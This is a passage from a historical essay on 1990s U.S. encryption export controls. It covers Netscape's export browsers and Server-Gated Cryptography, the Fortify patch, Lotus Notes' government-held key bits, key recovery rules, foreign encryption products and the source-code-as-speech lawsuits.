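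A stronger domestic edition could also hurt sales abroad because, as Diffie and Landau observe, it shows foreign customers that they are getting less than the company's best. In June 1996, Netscape's chief executive, Barksdale, told a Senate subcommittee that foreign customers would not buy the 40-bit product, and he quoted a South African competitor's advertisement: "Why limit your security?" (Barksdale 1996, in *1996 Congressional Hearings*). Barksdale was lobbying for a bill to loosen the controls, and his claim can't have been true of the free browser, since nearly everyone abroad was using it. It is more believable for the server software that Netscape sold to large companies.

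The strong edition provided 128-bit encryption only when the server also supported it. The edition included the 40-bit mode so that it could communicate with export products, and an American using it still got 40-bit encryption from a server that offered nothing better. VeriSign's Web site was limited to 40 bits in 1997. Companies with foreign offices had the same problem on their internal networks. Barksdale gave the example of a firm that could use 128 bits between two American offices but only 40 between Billings, Montana, and Berlin.

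It is less clear how much of this the government intended. The FBI told the National Research Council that export controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products within the United States. In *Prepared Testimony of Roberta R. Katz* (1996), Netscape's general counsel complained that officials were using the controls to steer American consumers. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* supports part of her complaint. It describes how the Clinton administration, which had no power over domestic encryption, used export rules to promote key recovery in the United States, relying on companies' reluctance to make two versions of their products.

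Weak demand was also a cause. The National Research Council noted that companies would have made strong products for the American market alone if enough customers had wanted them. Few people anywhere used encryption, and the council couldn't separate the effect of the controls from that of indifference. With browsers, both causes seem to have mattered. The export limit determined which edition was easiest to get, and most Americans didn't care enough about key length to look for the other one.

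### The bank certificate that switched on 128 bits

Banks cared more about key length. Netscape could not sell Deutsche Bank the security it wanted, and Katz told Congress that a German company, Brokat, got its start largely by filling this gap. Brokat wrote small programs that ran inside the browser and encrypted data with stronger keys before it went through Netscape's 40-bit connection. Katz expected the export limits to cost Netscape at least $40 million in European sales to banks and other companies in 1996.

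The government had long been more lenient with banks than with other customers, and in June 1997 it extended this leniency to browsers. A Netscape press release, reposted to a mailing list as *Netscape, 128-bit export* (1997), announced permission to export 128-bit server software to certified banks worldwide. Anyone abroad who already had Communicator, the latest version of Netscape's browser, could use strong encryption with those banks without downloading anything.

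This was possible because the export edition of Communicator already contained the strong ciphers. Netscape called the system International Step-Up. Microsoft called its equivalent Server-Gated Cryptography, and that name is now generally used for both.

1. A bank bought a special certificate from VeriSign, which issued it only to institutions that the export licence covered. The certificate contained an extra field permitting strong encryption.
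2. A customer abroad connected to the bank. The export browser began as usual by offering the server only weak ciphers.
3. The server sent its certificate. The browser looked for the extra field and checked that the certificate came from one of the few issuers allowed to grant it. The data needed for this check was already in the browser.
4. If the certificate passed, the browser began the negotiation again and offered 128-bit ciphers too. Netscape's browser completed the weak connection first and then renegotiated, while Microsoft's started again as soon as it had examined the certificate.
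5. The server chose a strong cipher, and the rest of the session used it. With any other server, the browser stayed at export strength.

Elgamal, Weinstein and Weinstein (2000), in *SSL step-up*, patented Netscape's version. Microsoft's *Server-Gated Cryptography* stresses that the customer has nothing to install.

The arrangement moved the government's control from the software to the certificates. The software maker could now send strong encryption to everyone, and the certificate issuer decided who could use it, which made the limit easy to adjust. In March 1999 the Commerce Department allowed VeriSign to sell the certificates to online merchants, insurers, health-care organisations and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, as InternetNews' *VeriSign To Expand Sale of 128-Bit Certificates* reported. Browsers already in use around the world could connect to these customers at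 128 bits without an update.

Officials could in principle have tightened the limit in much the same way. The certificates expired every year, and in *VeriSign OK'd for strong-crypto exports*, Cook (1999) warned that companies relying on them were exposed to any change in the rules. For instance, he worried that the government might later demand a copy of the certificate's private key. Cook worked for C2Net, which sold a rival route to strong encryption, but the risk he described follows from the design of the certificate system.

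The system also gave VeriSign a strong market position. A competing issuer couldn't offer the same service unless the browser contained its data, and VeriSign's had been there for more than a year. According to Cook, VeriSign charged $895 a year for the special certificate and $349 for an ordinary one.

### The patch that removed the lock

The lock depended on the browser, which ran on a computer that the user controlled. *Fortify for Netscape* (McKay, 1997) describes a free program that made the browser's strong mode always available. McKay notes that Netscape's cipher functions had no built-in limit on key length. The export edition generated 40-bit secrets and padded them with public material. Fortify altered the browser's program file in a few places so that the browser generated 128-bit secrets whenever the server could use them. It added no new ciphers or supporting software, and the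 user could reverse the change by running Fortify again.

A patched browser was as strong as the domestic edition and could use strong encryption with any server that supported it, even one without a special certificate. Switching to the strong mode also removed the 512-bit limit on public keys, because that limit applied only to the export modes.

Fortify worked on Communicator 4 and also on Navigator 3, which had no strong mode for banks to unlock. Navigator 3 already contained a full-strength RC4 cipher, because its export mode shortened the secret part of the key without changing the cipher. Every export edition of this kind therefore relied on a software switch to limit its encryption, even if its maker never meant to offer a strong mode abroad.

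The certificates were hard to forge, but they did not prevent this, because Fortify changed the program that checked them. A bank or merchant also could not tell from the connection that a customer had a patched export edition, because the patched browser used the same ciphers as the domestic edition and identified itself to servers as the domestic edition.

Nobody could break a 128-bit key by brute force, but one skilled programmer could change when a browser used one, and anyone could then make the same change by running his program. A limit that depends on a software switch is therefore only as secure as the switch, however strong the encryption. Netscape's switch had very little protection, and the company had no way to repair the copies already abroad.

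Netscape could have made later versions harder to patch. Fortify changed only files whose size and digital fingerprint matched a browser version it supported, so every new release needed an updated patch. McKay's project kept up, and Webster (1998), in *Fortify for Netscape*, announced support for Netscape 4.5. When a strong edition for Linux on PowerPC computers came out for Americans and Canadians only, Fortify released a patch for everyone else at about the same time, according to Linux Today's *Two new strong encryption options for LinuxPPC version of Netscape*.

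By 1999 Netscape itself was offering a patch that raised its export edition from 56 to 128 bits. Previously, users had to download the whole browser again to get the stronger encryption. The patch was legal only for residents of the United States and Canada, but Computerworld New Zealand's *Netscape offers added security browser* reports that users only had to claim to live there. A Netscape manager admitted that anyone in the world could do so and said the company couldn't prevent people from breaking the law.

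### How many people used the patch

The lock looks much more effective when judged by how many people removed it. In VeriSign's figures from seventeen months after McKay described Fortify, virtually every browser outside the United States was still in the export group. That group may include some patched copies, depending on how VeriSign counted. If VeriSign relied on what browsers reported about themselves, it would have counted patched copies as domestic editions, and there were too few of them to noticeably affect the figures.

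The American figure is better evidence that users rarely changed their browsers. Americans could get the strong edition legally and free from a well-known company, yet by VeriSign's count at least three quarters of browsers were still export editions. Foreigners had to hear about Fortify, trust an unfamiliar program to alter their browser, and repeat the process after an upgrade. Netscape's security screen also gave users little reason to worry, because it described a 40-bit key as "medium-grade" encryption.

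Fortify could reach only part of the market because it worked only on Netscape, whose share of browser use had fallen to 25 percent by the time the company released its own patch. The certificates reached far more people because only the Web site had to do anything.

A lock that most people leave in place may still be useful to an intelligence agency. The National Research Council reasoned that encryption software which people have to find and install separately threatens eavesdropping less than encryption built into popular products, because fewer people use it. By that reasoning, the lock helped agencies collect the communications of people who took no precautions, because it kept most ordinary Web traffic at 40 bits. It did almost nothing to keep strong encryption from a particular adversary who was willing to run a patch.

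The same inertia kept weak browsers in use after the rules changed. In 2000 Netscape began offering a 128-bit edition worldwide in 23 languages, as InternetNews' *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser* reported. In 2003 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of New Jersey's *Determining if Your Browser Supports 128-bit Encryption* still explained how to check for a 40-bit or 56-bit browser and told users who had one to upgrade.

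## Stronger keys in exchange for government access: Lotus Notes and key recovery

When the government let foreign bank customers use 128-bit browsers in 1997, it counted on the banks to give investigators the records they were entitled to see. Makers of other products could also exceed the 40-bit limit, but they had to build in, or promise to build in, a way for officials to read the encrypted data. Lotus, a subsidiary of IBM, negotiated such an arrangement for its email program Notes in January 1996, and the working feature reached hundreds of thousands of foreign users. In December 1996 the Commerce Department offered to let companies in general export 56-bit products immediately if they promised to develop key recovery. That offer drew dozens of promises but led to only a few products.

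The idea came from the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in early 1993 as a replacement for DES. Clipper used an 80-bit cipher, and each device had a master key that would be split between federal agencies so that investigators could decrypt its traffic, an arrangement officials called key escrow. The government adopted the design as a federal standard in 1994, but Diffie and Landau report that few adopted it. The NSA also offered manufacturers a software equivalent and a version with an unclassified cipher, in which outside parties would hold the keys. According to EE Times' *Lotus, NSA sing in same key* (1996), the manufacturers rejected every form of key escrow. By the end of 1996 the term had such a bad reputation that officials preferred "key recovery".

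### A 64-bit key with 24 bits set aside

Lotus sold Notes, which organisations used for email and shared documents, in a North American Edition and an International Edition. In *Differential Workfactor Cryptography* (1996), Charlie Kaufman of Iris Associates, the Lotus unit that developed Notes, explains how the International Edition of Release 4 left most eavesdroppers with 64 bits of the key to search, but the American government with only 40.

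Both editions used 64-bit keys, the longest that the encryption software Lotus had licensed from another company could handle. Foreign customers therefore got keys as long as the Americans' keys, which the export browsers of the time didn't give them. The difference lay in what travelled with the key:

1. The sender's copy of Notes picks a random 64-bit key for the message.
2. It combines 24 of those bits with random padding and encrypts them with a public key that the US government supplied to Lotus. Lotus called the result the Workfactor Reduction Field and attached it to the encrypted data.
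3. The sender's copy also sends the full key and the padding, encrypted so that only the recipient can read them.
4. The recipient's copy can't decrypt the field, because only the government has the matching private key. But it has everything it needs to repeat step 2. If its result differs from the field that arrived, or if no field arrived, it refuses to decrypt the message.

An official who intercepted the message could decrypt the field, learn 24 bits of the key and search for the other 40. Anyone else had to search for all 64, which meant about 16.8 million (2^24) times as many possible keys. At the speed of the machine that broke DES in 1998, trying every 64-bit key would take about six and a half years, compared with 12 seconds for every 40-bit key. Notes was therefore no harder for the NSA to break than any other 40-bit product, but it gave customers more protection against everyone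 else.

The padding had to stay secret for this to work. There are only 16.8 million possible values for 24 bits, and every copy of Notes contained the government's public key. An attacker who knew the padding could encrypt each value until one matched the field, then search for the remaining 40 bits. This would take 2^24 + 2^40 trials, barely more than the government's 2^40.

Lotus included the field only with keys that kept data secret. It left the field off keys that proved a user's identity, so the government got no help in logging on as someone else. Lotus also omitted the field from data used only within the North American Edition, but included it when an American exchanged confidential mail with someone who used the International Edition.

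Kaufman admits that software alone can't fully prevent tampering. Proposals to track AI chips have the same problem wherever they rely on software. The check in step 4 was meant to make tampering awkward, because removing the field from outgoing mail worked only if the recipient's copy had also been altered to accept mail without it. Netscape's lock was weaker, because patching one browser was enough to remove it. Still, a group that wanted privacy from the American government could alter all its copies of Notes, or encrypt its messages with another program before putting them into Notes.

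Kaufman (1998), in *Lotus Notes signature / encryption*, calls the field a "backdoor." He rates the International Edition considerably stronger than the exportable versions of SSL, but much weaker than programs such as PGP, which people abroad could already get. The International Edition also had a weakness unrelated to the field, because it protected its message keys with 512-bit public keys, as the export browsers did. Kaufman thought breaking one of these public keys was clearly feasible, and an attacker who did so would not need to search through the possible 64-bit message keys.

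Kaufman also objected to his own product on political grounds. He wrote that anyone who used it tacitly supported the government's claim that key escrow was a practical compromise. But he thought using ordinary weak encryption was worse, because it suggested that weak encryption was good enough.

### What Swedish users learned in 1997

In November 1997 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that most of Sweden's 400,000 to 500,000 Notes users did not know about the arrangement. *Secret Swedish E-Mail Can Be Read by the U.S.A* (Laurin and Froste, 1997) lists all 349 members of parliament, 15,000 tax agency employees and defence department staff among the users. Jan Karlsson, the defence department's head of data security, said he hadn't known. Gunnar Grenfors, the director of parliament, hadn't known either. He said that parliament handled sensitive information about Sweden's interests and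 should not leave the keys to it with the United States or anyone else.

The central claim is sound. Eileen Rudden, a Lotus vice president, confirmed to the paper that the American government had access to 24 of the 64 key bits in the version sold abroad, and her account matches the technical description Kaufman had published 22 months earlier. The paper was less accurate in describing the keys as deposited with American authorities, which suggests a store of Swedish keys in Washington. The government needed no such store because it held a single private key and each message carried its own 24 bits.

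Using a single key also increased the potential damage from a leak. Anyone who obtained the key could reduce the protection of every International Edition message to 40 bits, including messages intercepted years before. The security chief of the manufacturer SKF raised a similar concern when he complained that the Americans acted as if no crooks worked in their own agencies. Lotus could not tell the paper which authorities had access or what rules they followed.

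Lotus had publicly announced the field at a large security conference in San Francisco, and the trade press described it correctly within days. But people who choose software for a tax agency may not follow cryptography conferences, and *Only NSA can listen, so that's OK* (Campbell, 1999) accuses Lotus of playing the feature down afterwards. Campbell, a journalist who investigated electronic surveillance, names the German defence ministry and the French education ministry among the other customers.

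A security body of SAF, the Swedish employers' organisation, surveyed companies about leaving keys in the United States, and the 60 or so that replied were firmly against it. They feared that their business secrets could leak or come out through a foreign court case. The survey doesn't show what companies went on to buy, though, and Laurin and Froste report no Swedish agency giving up Notes. In May 1999, eighteen months after the Swedish story, Lotus won a contract for 500,000 users in the Russian education system, according to Campbell.

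That year Adam Back, who had coordinated one of the 40-bit searches of 1995, reverse-engineered the program and found the government's public key inside. Back (1999), in *NSA aka 'Big Brother' in Lotus Notes*, reports that the key was named "Big Brother". He attributed the name to an IBM employee's sense of humour, or resentment at having to build the feature. The discovery did not allow anyone to read users' mail, because decrypting the field requires the matching private key.

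### The offer of December 1996

Lotus had negotiated terms for one product, but the rule that Commerce published in the Federal Register on December 30, 1996 set terms for all exporters. It kept the quick review for 40-bit software and added two ways to export software with longer keys.

| Product | Longest key | What the exporter had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-market software | 40 bits | pass a review of 7 or 15 days |
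| Product without key recovery | 56 bits | file a plan to develop or sell key recovery, and renew permission every six months until the end of 1998 |
| Product with key recovery | no limit | pass one review and name an approved holder of the keys |
| Anything else | decided case by case | apply for a licence |

Officials wanted manufacturers to earn income from 56-bit exports while they developed recoverable products. Manufacturers had to commit to producing key recovery products, and other sellers had to commit to including key recovery in what they sold. Each company set out its plan in a letter from senior management, with steps, benchmarks and milestones. It could support the plan with evidence such as membership of a government committee on key management. The bureau promised an answer within 15 days. It then judged each renewal on a progress report that compared the company's work with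 the milestones in its plan.

The final product under the plan had to meet much stricter conditions. Its encryption could not work until officials with legal authority could recover the key without the user's knowledge. Everything it encrypted had to identify the key recovery agent, the person or organisation that held the key or could reconstruct it. The product also had to resist attempts to disable these functions, and it could not exchange data with another recovery product that had its recovery function disabled.

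The rule also required each agent to give the bureau the name, birth date and social security number of every employee with access to keys. Those employees needed either a recent government security clearance or both a clean criminal record and a good credit check. An agent had to deliver a key within two hours of a lawful request and keep the request confidential. A company could act as its own agent if the staff who held the keys were sufficiently independent of the rest of the organisation. Agents could be based abroad if the bureau accepted them, in consultation with the host government where appropriate.

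Key recovery on these terms gave officials more than the Lotus field did, because they would get the whole key and would not have to search for any part of it. In return, the customer could use a key of any length, which would keep out every attacker except those who could get the key from the agent.

### The argument over access

The 1997 edition of *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, part of the Commerce Department's annual review of its export controls, warns that terrorists and drug smugglers could use encryption to conceal their plans. Police could already listen to a suspect's calls with a court's permission, but an unbreakable cipher would make that permission worthless. Key recovery was meant to preserve this access while giving honest users much stronger protection against thieves and competitors than 40-bit keys did. Officials added that companies would want the feature too, because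 an employee who lost a key or quit in anger could leave a company unable to read its own files.

Some evidence also suggested that export controls had worked. Kaufman opposed them, but he conceded in 1996 that no encryption product had come into mass use worldwide and that most communications were still unencrypted. Officials therefore had reason to ask for another means of access if they loosened the controls.

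Diffie and Landau object that most American interception targets other countries, many of them friendly, and that officials talked about criminals because spying on friends is awkward to defend in public. Commerce did list intelligence and foreign policy among its reasons, so it didn't entirely conceal this purpose. The objection still matters for foreign sales, because the phrase "proper legal authority" in the rule could reassure an American who trusted American courts but would do much less to reassure a Swedish official whose correspondence might interest the NSA.

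In May 1997, eleven cryptographers and computer scientists published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). The group included Diffie, Blaze and Rivest, who had worked on the 1996 key-length estimates. Several of the eleven worked for technology companies. They examined what it would take to build key recovery, leaving aside whether it would help the police. They argued that the difficulties came from what governments were asking for, so a better design could not remove them.

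Governments wanted keys for communications as well as for stored files. A company may well need to recover the key to an encrypted archive, but it hardly ever needs the key to a past telephone call or Web session. If a session key fails, the two sides notice immediately and agree on a new one. So only the government gains from recovering communications keys, while the user bears the cost and the risk.

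Officials' demands for secrecy and speed made the problem harder. A company that keeps spare keys for its own use can lock them in a bank's safe deposit box, and it wants a record of everyone who asks for one. Officials wanted a key within two hours, at any time of day, without the owner finding out. Someone therefore had to keep the keys within quick reach for years and release them without the owner's oversight, which made them a target for outsiders and dishonest staff. Abelson and colleagues thought that building a secure system on this scale was far beyond their field's abilities.

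They also raised a problem with digital signatures. A signature binds its owner because nobody else has the key that made it. If a recovery agent holds a copy, the owner can plausibly deny having signed. Neither users nor police need to recover signature keys, but some products used one key for both signing and encrypting, so a recovery system would collect those products' signature keys anyway.

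Supporters of the policy replied that key recovery was practical because a group of companies called the Key Recovery Alliance was already developing products. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues answered in the second edition of *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, & Trusted Third Party Encryption* (1998) that many of these products served narrow uses and did not show what would happen if everyone had to use them. They also pointed out that the government's specifications dealt with the easier half of the problem, testing whether officials could get a key when they were entitled to it but giving no method for preventing everyone else from getting it.

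This reply is persuasive about scale, the most ambitious part of the government's plan, but weaker against a limited system. Abelson and colleagues accept that a bank or a manufacturer could manage the risk of keeping keys to its own archives, and the Lotus field operated for years without any known leak of the private key. But a limited system would have done little for the police, since a suspect could choose a product without key recovery.

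### Promises without products

Companies signed up readily. According to Commerce's 1997 report, 40 had filed plans, including some of the largest American software and hardware makers. The bureau had approved 32 and rejected none. By February 1998 it had approved 47, with five more pending, according to a statement relayed to a mailing list in *BXA, UK Ban, McCain-Kerrey* (1998).

By the time of the 1997 report, only eight companies had submitted key recovery products for review, and the bureau had approved four. It had also approved four American organisations as key recovery agents, each of which held its own keys, although Commerce had set out to create a worldwide network of trusted agents. In mid-1998 Abelson and colleagues still knew of no design that met both the government's demands and users' needs for security and low cost.

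The first year was a short time in which to build such a product, which accounts for some of the gap. The terms of the offer explain more of it. By the bureau's own estimate a plan took 40 hours to write and each six-monthly progress report took eight. A company that joined at the start and renewed three times would spend

40 + 3 × 8 = 64 hours

on this paperwork over two years, not counting its reports on shipments. In exchange it could sell 56-bit products in every country except seven under American embargo or similar restrictions. For companies that made half their sales abroad, this was a very cheap permit.

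Companies that failed to deliver would also have lost little. After the end of 1998, a company could keep servicing its 56-bit customers without a new commitment and could apply to sell them additional copies in proportion to what they already had, but it would lose the right to sell freely to new customers. Companies could also hope that the policy would change before then, as it did.

The offer held a much larger reward for companies that actually built key recovery, because they could export keys of any length. If foreign customers had been willing to accept recovery in return for 128-bit encryption, this should have attracted makers whose rivals were limited to 56 bits. So few companies tried for it that they probably expected little demand. In early 1997 they had told Commerce, in comments on the rule, that no market existed for the feature. These companies wanted looser controls and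 so had a reason to understate demand, but their product decisions are consistent with what they said.

Commerce hoped the market would solve the problem. Its 1997 report predicted that American exporters would gain a larger share of "growing world demand for key recovery-based products". For that to happen, customers had to pay for a feature that mainly benefited a government, in most cases a foreign one. The policy thus relied on voluntary purchases to achieve the nearly universal use that police needed.

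Foreigners did buy Notes in very large numbers with the government's field inside, but they were buying an email and document system, and many didn't know the field was there. The 1998 edition of *Encryption (Section 742.15)* observes that few customers evaluated a product's cryptography before buying and that most went by price, features and advertised strength. Notes did well on advertised strength because Lotus could claim 64 bits. When a product was sold as key recovery, customers could tell what they were getting, and those who objected could look elsewhere. The same report cites a count of 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries in 1997. Some of their makers used the American controls in their marketing, as Barksdale had complained.

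### How the condition ended

The government made exceptions to key recovery almost from the beginning. In May 1997 it exempted certain financial products. FBI director Louis Freeh described the exemption as a reward for the banks' history of cooperation, according to FindLaw's *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle*. The exemption covered only financial transactions at first, but in September 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* extended it to general-purpose products of any key length for banks in specified countries, except those that encrypted speech.

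On September 16, 1998, Vice President Gore announced that makers of 56-bit products would no longer need a key recovery plan. Commerce put this into its regulations on December 31, the day the two-year offer was due to expire. Companies could now export 56-bit products after a single technical review, and those with existing plans did not have to renew them. According to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*, a company with a key recovery product no longer had to submit its agent for approval and only had to identify the agent after exporting. The policy update also dropped the recovery requirement, at any key length, for the insurers, merchants and other customers to whom VeriSign could sell its special certificates from March 1999.

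Support within the government had weakened by then. Diffie and Landau describe how the emphasis on crime gradually shaped the proposals to suit the police, who wanted access to one suspect at a time under a court order. The intelligence agencies wanted to monitor traffic broadly and secretly, and they argued less for the proposals as these moved away from that goal.

Officials still wanted some access. The new policy favoured what it called recoverable products, which included any system that let a network administrator give police the readable text without the user's help or knowledge. No outside agent held any keys. Exporters could get broad licences to sell these products to commercial firms in 41 countries for internal use. Many corporate systems already let an administrator read what passed through a server, and companies had their own reasons for wanting this, so makers could meet the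 definition with products that customers would buy.

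## How the limits were bypassed and why they ended in 2000

By the end of 1998 an American company could export 56-bit products after a single review, but people abroad had been getting much stronger encryption for years. Some was American code that had left the country over the internet or on paper, and some came from foreign programmers and manufacturers, who needed no American licence for their own work. Fortify, the Australian patch for Netscape's browser, combined the two by unlocking American ciphers.

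### American code printed as a book

The best-known American program to get around the controls was PGP, which encrypts email. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no previous experience in cryptography, built it from widely known techniques and gave it keys far longer than the export rules allowed. According to Reinhold (1999), *Strong Cryptography*, a Cato Institute paper that argues against the controls, an unknown person posted PGP to the internet and it spread around the world. The government investigated Zimmermann at length but never charged him, apparently because it could not determine who had exported the program.

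A federal grand jury in San Jose spent more than a year on the PGP case and gave no reason for dropping it. Diffie and Landau suspect that one factor was MIT Press's publication of PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government did not dispute that the First Amendment protected the book. A trial over the program would have raised the question of why the same code was legal in print.

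In 1997 Zimmermann's company published the source code of PGP 5.0 in printed volumes. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the scanning errors and compiled the text into a working program. This was slow, but only one group had to do it, because everyone else could then download a copy.

Exporting source code on paper was worth the trouble because officials treated paper and disks differently. When the engineer Philip Karn asked about *Applied Cryptography*, the State Department allowed the book to be exported but ruled that a floppy disk of its source code was a munition. Karn sued, and in 1996 a federal judge in Washington ruled for the government. According to Altman and McGlone's *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*, the judge held that courts could not review the department's licensing decision and that controlling the disk did not violate free speech. Meanwhile,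 Digital Data Security Limited, a New Zealand company that sold an encryption toolkit, found the book on sale in an Auckland shop, where anyone could buy it and type in the code.

### Encryption written outside the United States

Foreign programmers could also write encryption software from published descriptions of the ciphers. Eric Young did this in Australia. His free library, SSLeay, implemented Netscape's SSL protocol at full strength, and other programmers could build it into their products. Altman and McGlone report that by 1996 a group in the United Kingdom was advertising Apache Web server software with 128-bit encryption that American companies could not match.

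Open-source programs made this easier. If an American program left the country with its source code but without encryption, foreign programmers could add the encryption themselves. Reinhold's list of places to find strong encryption includes a Mozilla Crypto Group with an SSLeay address.

European companies sold banks software that got around the 40-bit limit on exported American browsers. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, made WebSecure, which diverted a browser's traffic through its own Java programs and encrypted it with 128-bit RC4, so customers could keep their American browser and still have a strongly encrypted connection to the bank. Brokat, a German company, sold a browser add-on that did a similar job. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) quotes a presidential advisory committee's finding from September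 1998 that Brokat had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market, although it had scarcely existed four years earlier.

Encryption accounted for at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue. The company used it to win banks as customers, then sold them other electronic commerce software. An American company that lost a customer over key length could therefore lose much more than the price of the encryption.

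Most allied governments permitted this trade. COCOM, the Cold War body through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls, agreed in 1991 to free mass-market encryption software. *Crypto Law Survey* (Koops, 2005) records that most members followed the decision but the United States kept separate rules. New Zealand was also stricter than most. Its foreign ministry wrote that it might clear 40-bit RC4 and 512-bit public keys, the same limits the United States used, without an evaluation. Digital Data Security complained that a customer's request for a licence covering all of Switzerland would have required more than seven million export requests.

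### The Japanese chips of 1996

Software could cross a border as a file or a book, but encryption hardware had to come from a factory outside American control. In June 1996 the Japanese telephone company NTT and the Japanese subsidiary of RSA Data Security announced two chips that seemed to meet this requirement. The subsidiary had reportedly hired local cryptographers to recreate its parent's technology, so that no American product had to leave the United States.

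The chips used triple DES, which applies the DES cipher three times, and 1,024-bit public keys, twice the exportable length. The New York Times' *NYT on NTT/RSA Chips* (1996) describes triple DES as tripling the strength of DES, which greatly understates the difference. Adding just two bits to a key more than triples an attacker's work. Triple DES has an effective key length of at least 112 bits, so a brute-force search would take at least 2^56 (72 quadrillion) times as many trials as for DES. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security, told the newspaper that anyone in the government who had not yet seen the writing on the wall could see it now.

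The chips were as strong as Bidzos claimed, but there is little sign that they changed the market. American manufacturers had limited use for them because American export controls applied to any chip once it was imported. Paul (1996), writing on a mailing list, thought a company like Motorola could buy the chips in Japan for its telephone factories in Singapore and Malaysia. If it put them in equipment made in Illinois, it could sell that equipment freely only in the United States.

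Japan had its own export controls, and Mondaq's *Encryption Recent Developments in Japan* reports that it tightened them over the course of a year, though it is unclear whether this was before or after the announcement. In December 1997, eighteen months after the announcement, a count of foreign encryption products included only six from Japan. The number had risen to 18 by May 1999, but most of the new ones came from Mitsubishi. By then NTT's subsidiary NTT Data was buying from Radguard, an Israeli maker of encryption equipment. The chips were therefore evidence that a Japanese manufacturer could make strong encryption hardware, but not that foreign customers were buying it in quantity.

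### The 1999 count of foreign products

Hoffman and colleagues, most of them at George Washington University, produced the best-known evidence of foreign availability in June 1999. They started with a database that an American security company had kept from April 1993 to December 1997. They added to it by posting a call for information on newsgroups and mailing lists, checking trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searching the Web, which supplied most of the new entries.

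| | December 1997 | May 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign products | 656 | 805 |
| Countries making them | 29 | 35 |
| Products from the United Kingdom | 119 | 139 |
| Products from Germany | 76 | 104 |
| Products from Japan | 6 | 18 |

At least 167 of the 805 products, or about a fifth, used one of five ciphers stronger than DES. The count excludes products whose only strong cipher was 128-bit RC4, so the true number was probably higher. The team had bought or downloaded foreign products over the years and judged them about as good on average as American ones. *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* (Wolfe 1998), a Cato Institute paper published a few months earlier, had argued the same.

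Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that lobbied against the controls, paid for part of the survey. One of the survey's leaders worked for Network Associates, an American company that sold encryption. These ties don't make the count wrong, since the report lists the products by name, but they help explain why the team counted products rather than customers. A free program with a hundred users and a leading commercial firewall each added one to the total. Some of the growth in the count came from better searching. For instance, five of Mexico's six products were new to the list because the team had discovered a company founded in 1996.

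An earlier study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had looked at market share instead. In January 1996 the agencies concluded that American software still dominated world markets, and that American encryption remained the first choice wherever strong encryption was not available. They also found that every major producing country controlled encryption exports to some extent. But a foreign product labeled "DES" could win a sale even if it was less secure than advertised.

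Altman and McGlone report that critics faulted the study for neglecting the advantage of being first. As long as American companies supplied good enough encryption, few customers would try an unknown foreign product. Once export rules barred American companies from supplying it, a foreign company could become the established supplier, and American sellers might not win the customers back even after the rules changed.

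### Source code as speech

Two lawsuits challenged the distinction between paper and electronic text. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a new encryption algorithm on the internet, and the State Department ruled that his program was a munition. He argued that a licence requirement for publishing was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. Courts are very reluctant to allow such rules.

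In 1996 a federal district court in California held that source code is speech, and Bernstein won there. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed that the export controls were an illegal prior restraint on him. The panel's decision concerned source code, which programmers use to explain ideas to one another, and did not settle whether the ready-to-run programs that most customers buy had the same protection.

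The appeals court withdrew the ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. After issuing new rules in January 2000, the government asked the court to declare the dispute moot. The court agreed, so the government no longer risked the Supreme Court striking down the controls on source code altogether.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing code but required a licence for the electronic version. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that source code is mainly functional and only occasionally expresses ideas. In April 2000 a federal appeals court reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court left the controls in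 place and sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new export rules. It also accepted that national security could justify some regulation of such speech.

Junger's ruling lasted longer than Bernstein's, but it came three months after the government had ended the key-length limits. Neither case reached the Supreme Court or established a right to export encryption products.

### From the 64-bit line to the 2002 rule

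In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, COCOM's looser successor, agreed to control mass-market encryption only if its keys were longer than 64 bits. This limit was eight bits higher than the one the United States had just set for its own exporters. But it tightened the rules for countries that had followed COCOM's 1991 exemption, because they had not limited key length in mass-market software at all. Diffie and Landau call the agreement a coup for the Clinton administration, which had negotiated it behind the scenes. Reinhold cites a report that Sweden signed only after a threat of trade sanctions.

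The agreement let each country decide how to apply the limit. Finland, Ireland, Canada and Germany said they favoured liberal rules, and Israel and South Africa were not members. European opinion turned further against Washington after a report for the European Parliament in April 1999 described Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted commercial satellite traffic. Many Europeans concluded that its purpose was commercial espionage. Diffie and Landau write that governments with very different encryption policies, from Denmark's lack of controls to France's strict ones, united behind the need to protect their communications from American interception.

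On September 16, 1999, a year to the day after it had freed 56-bit products for export, the White House announced that key length would no longer be a main test for exports. The Commerce Department published the new rule on January 14, 2000. The department's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes three parts of the policy: a review of each product before sale, simpler reports after export, and licences for strong encryption exported to foreign governments, military organisations and countries of concern.

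The rule based export controls on the product and the customer instead of key length. Retail products were those sold widely and in large volume, not customised for each user, not extensively supported after sale and not intended to protect communications infrastructure. Their makers submitted them for one review and could ship them if the government had not replied within 30 days. Makers of other products could generally sell to private companies but needed a licence to sell to governments. Diffie and Landau, in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, give Windows NT with strong encryption as an example of a product the rule freed, and custom-built telephone switches as an example of one it did not.

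The new line was not always clear either. For example, it was hard to say whether a telephone company partly owned by the state was a government customer. The rule for open-source software was simple, since a programmer only had to tell the bureau when posting it.

In June 2000 the European Union announced the end of its encryption controls on trade among its members and close partners. On July 17 the Clinton administration responded by dropping licences for exports to the same countries, and the Commerce Department added the change to its regulations in October. Wassenaar's members then removed the key-length limit for mass-market products.

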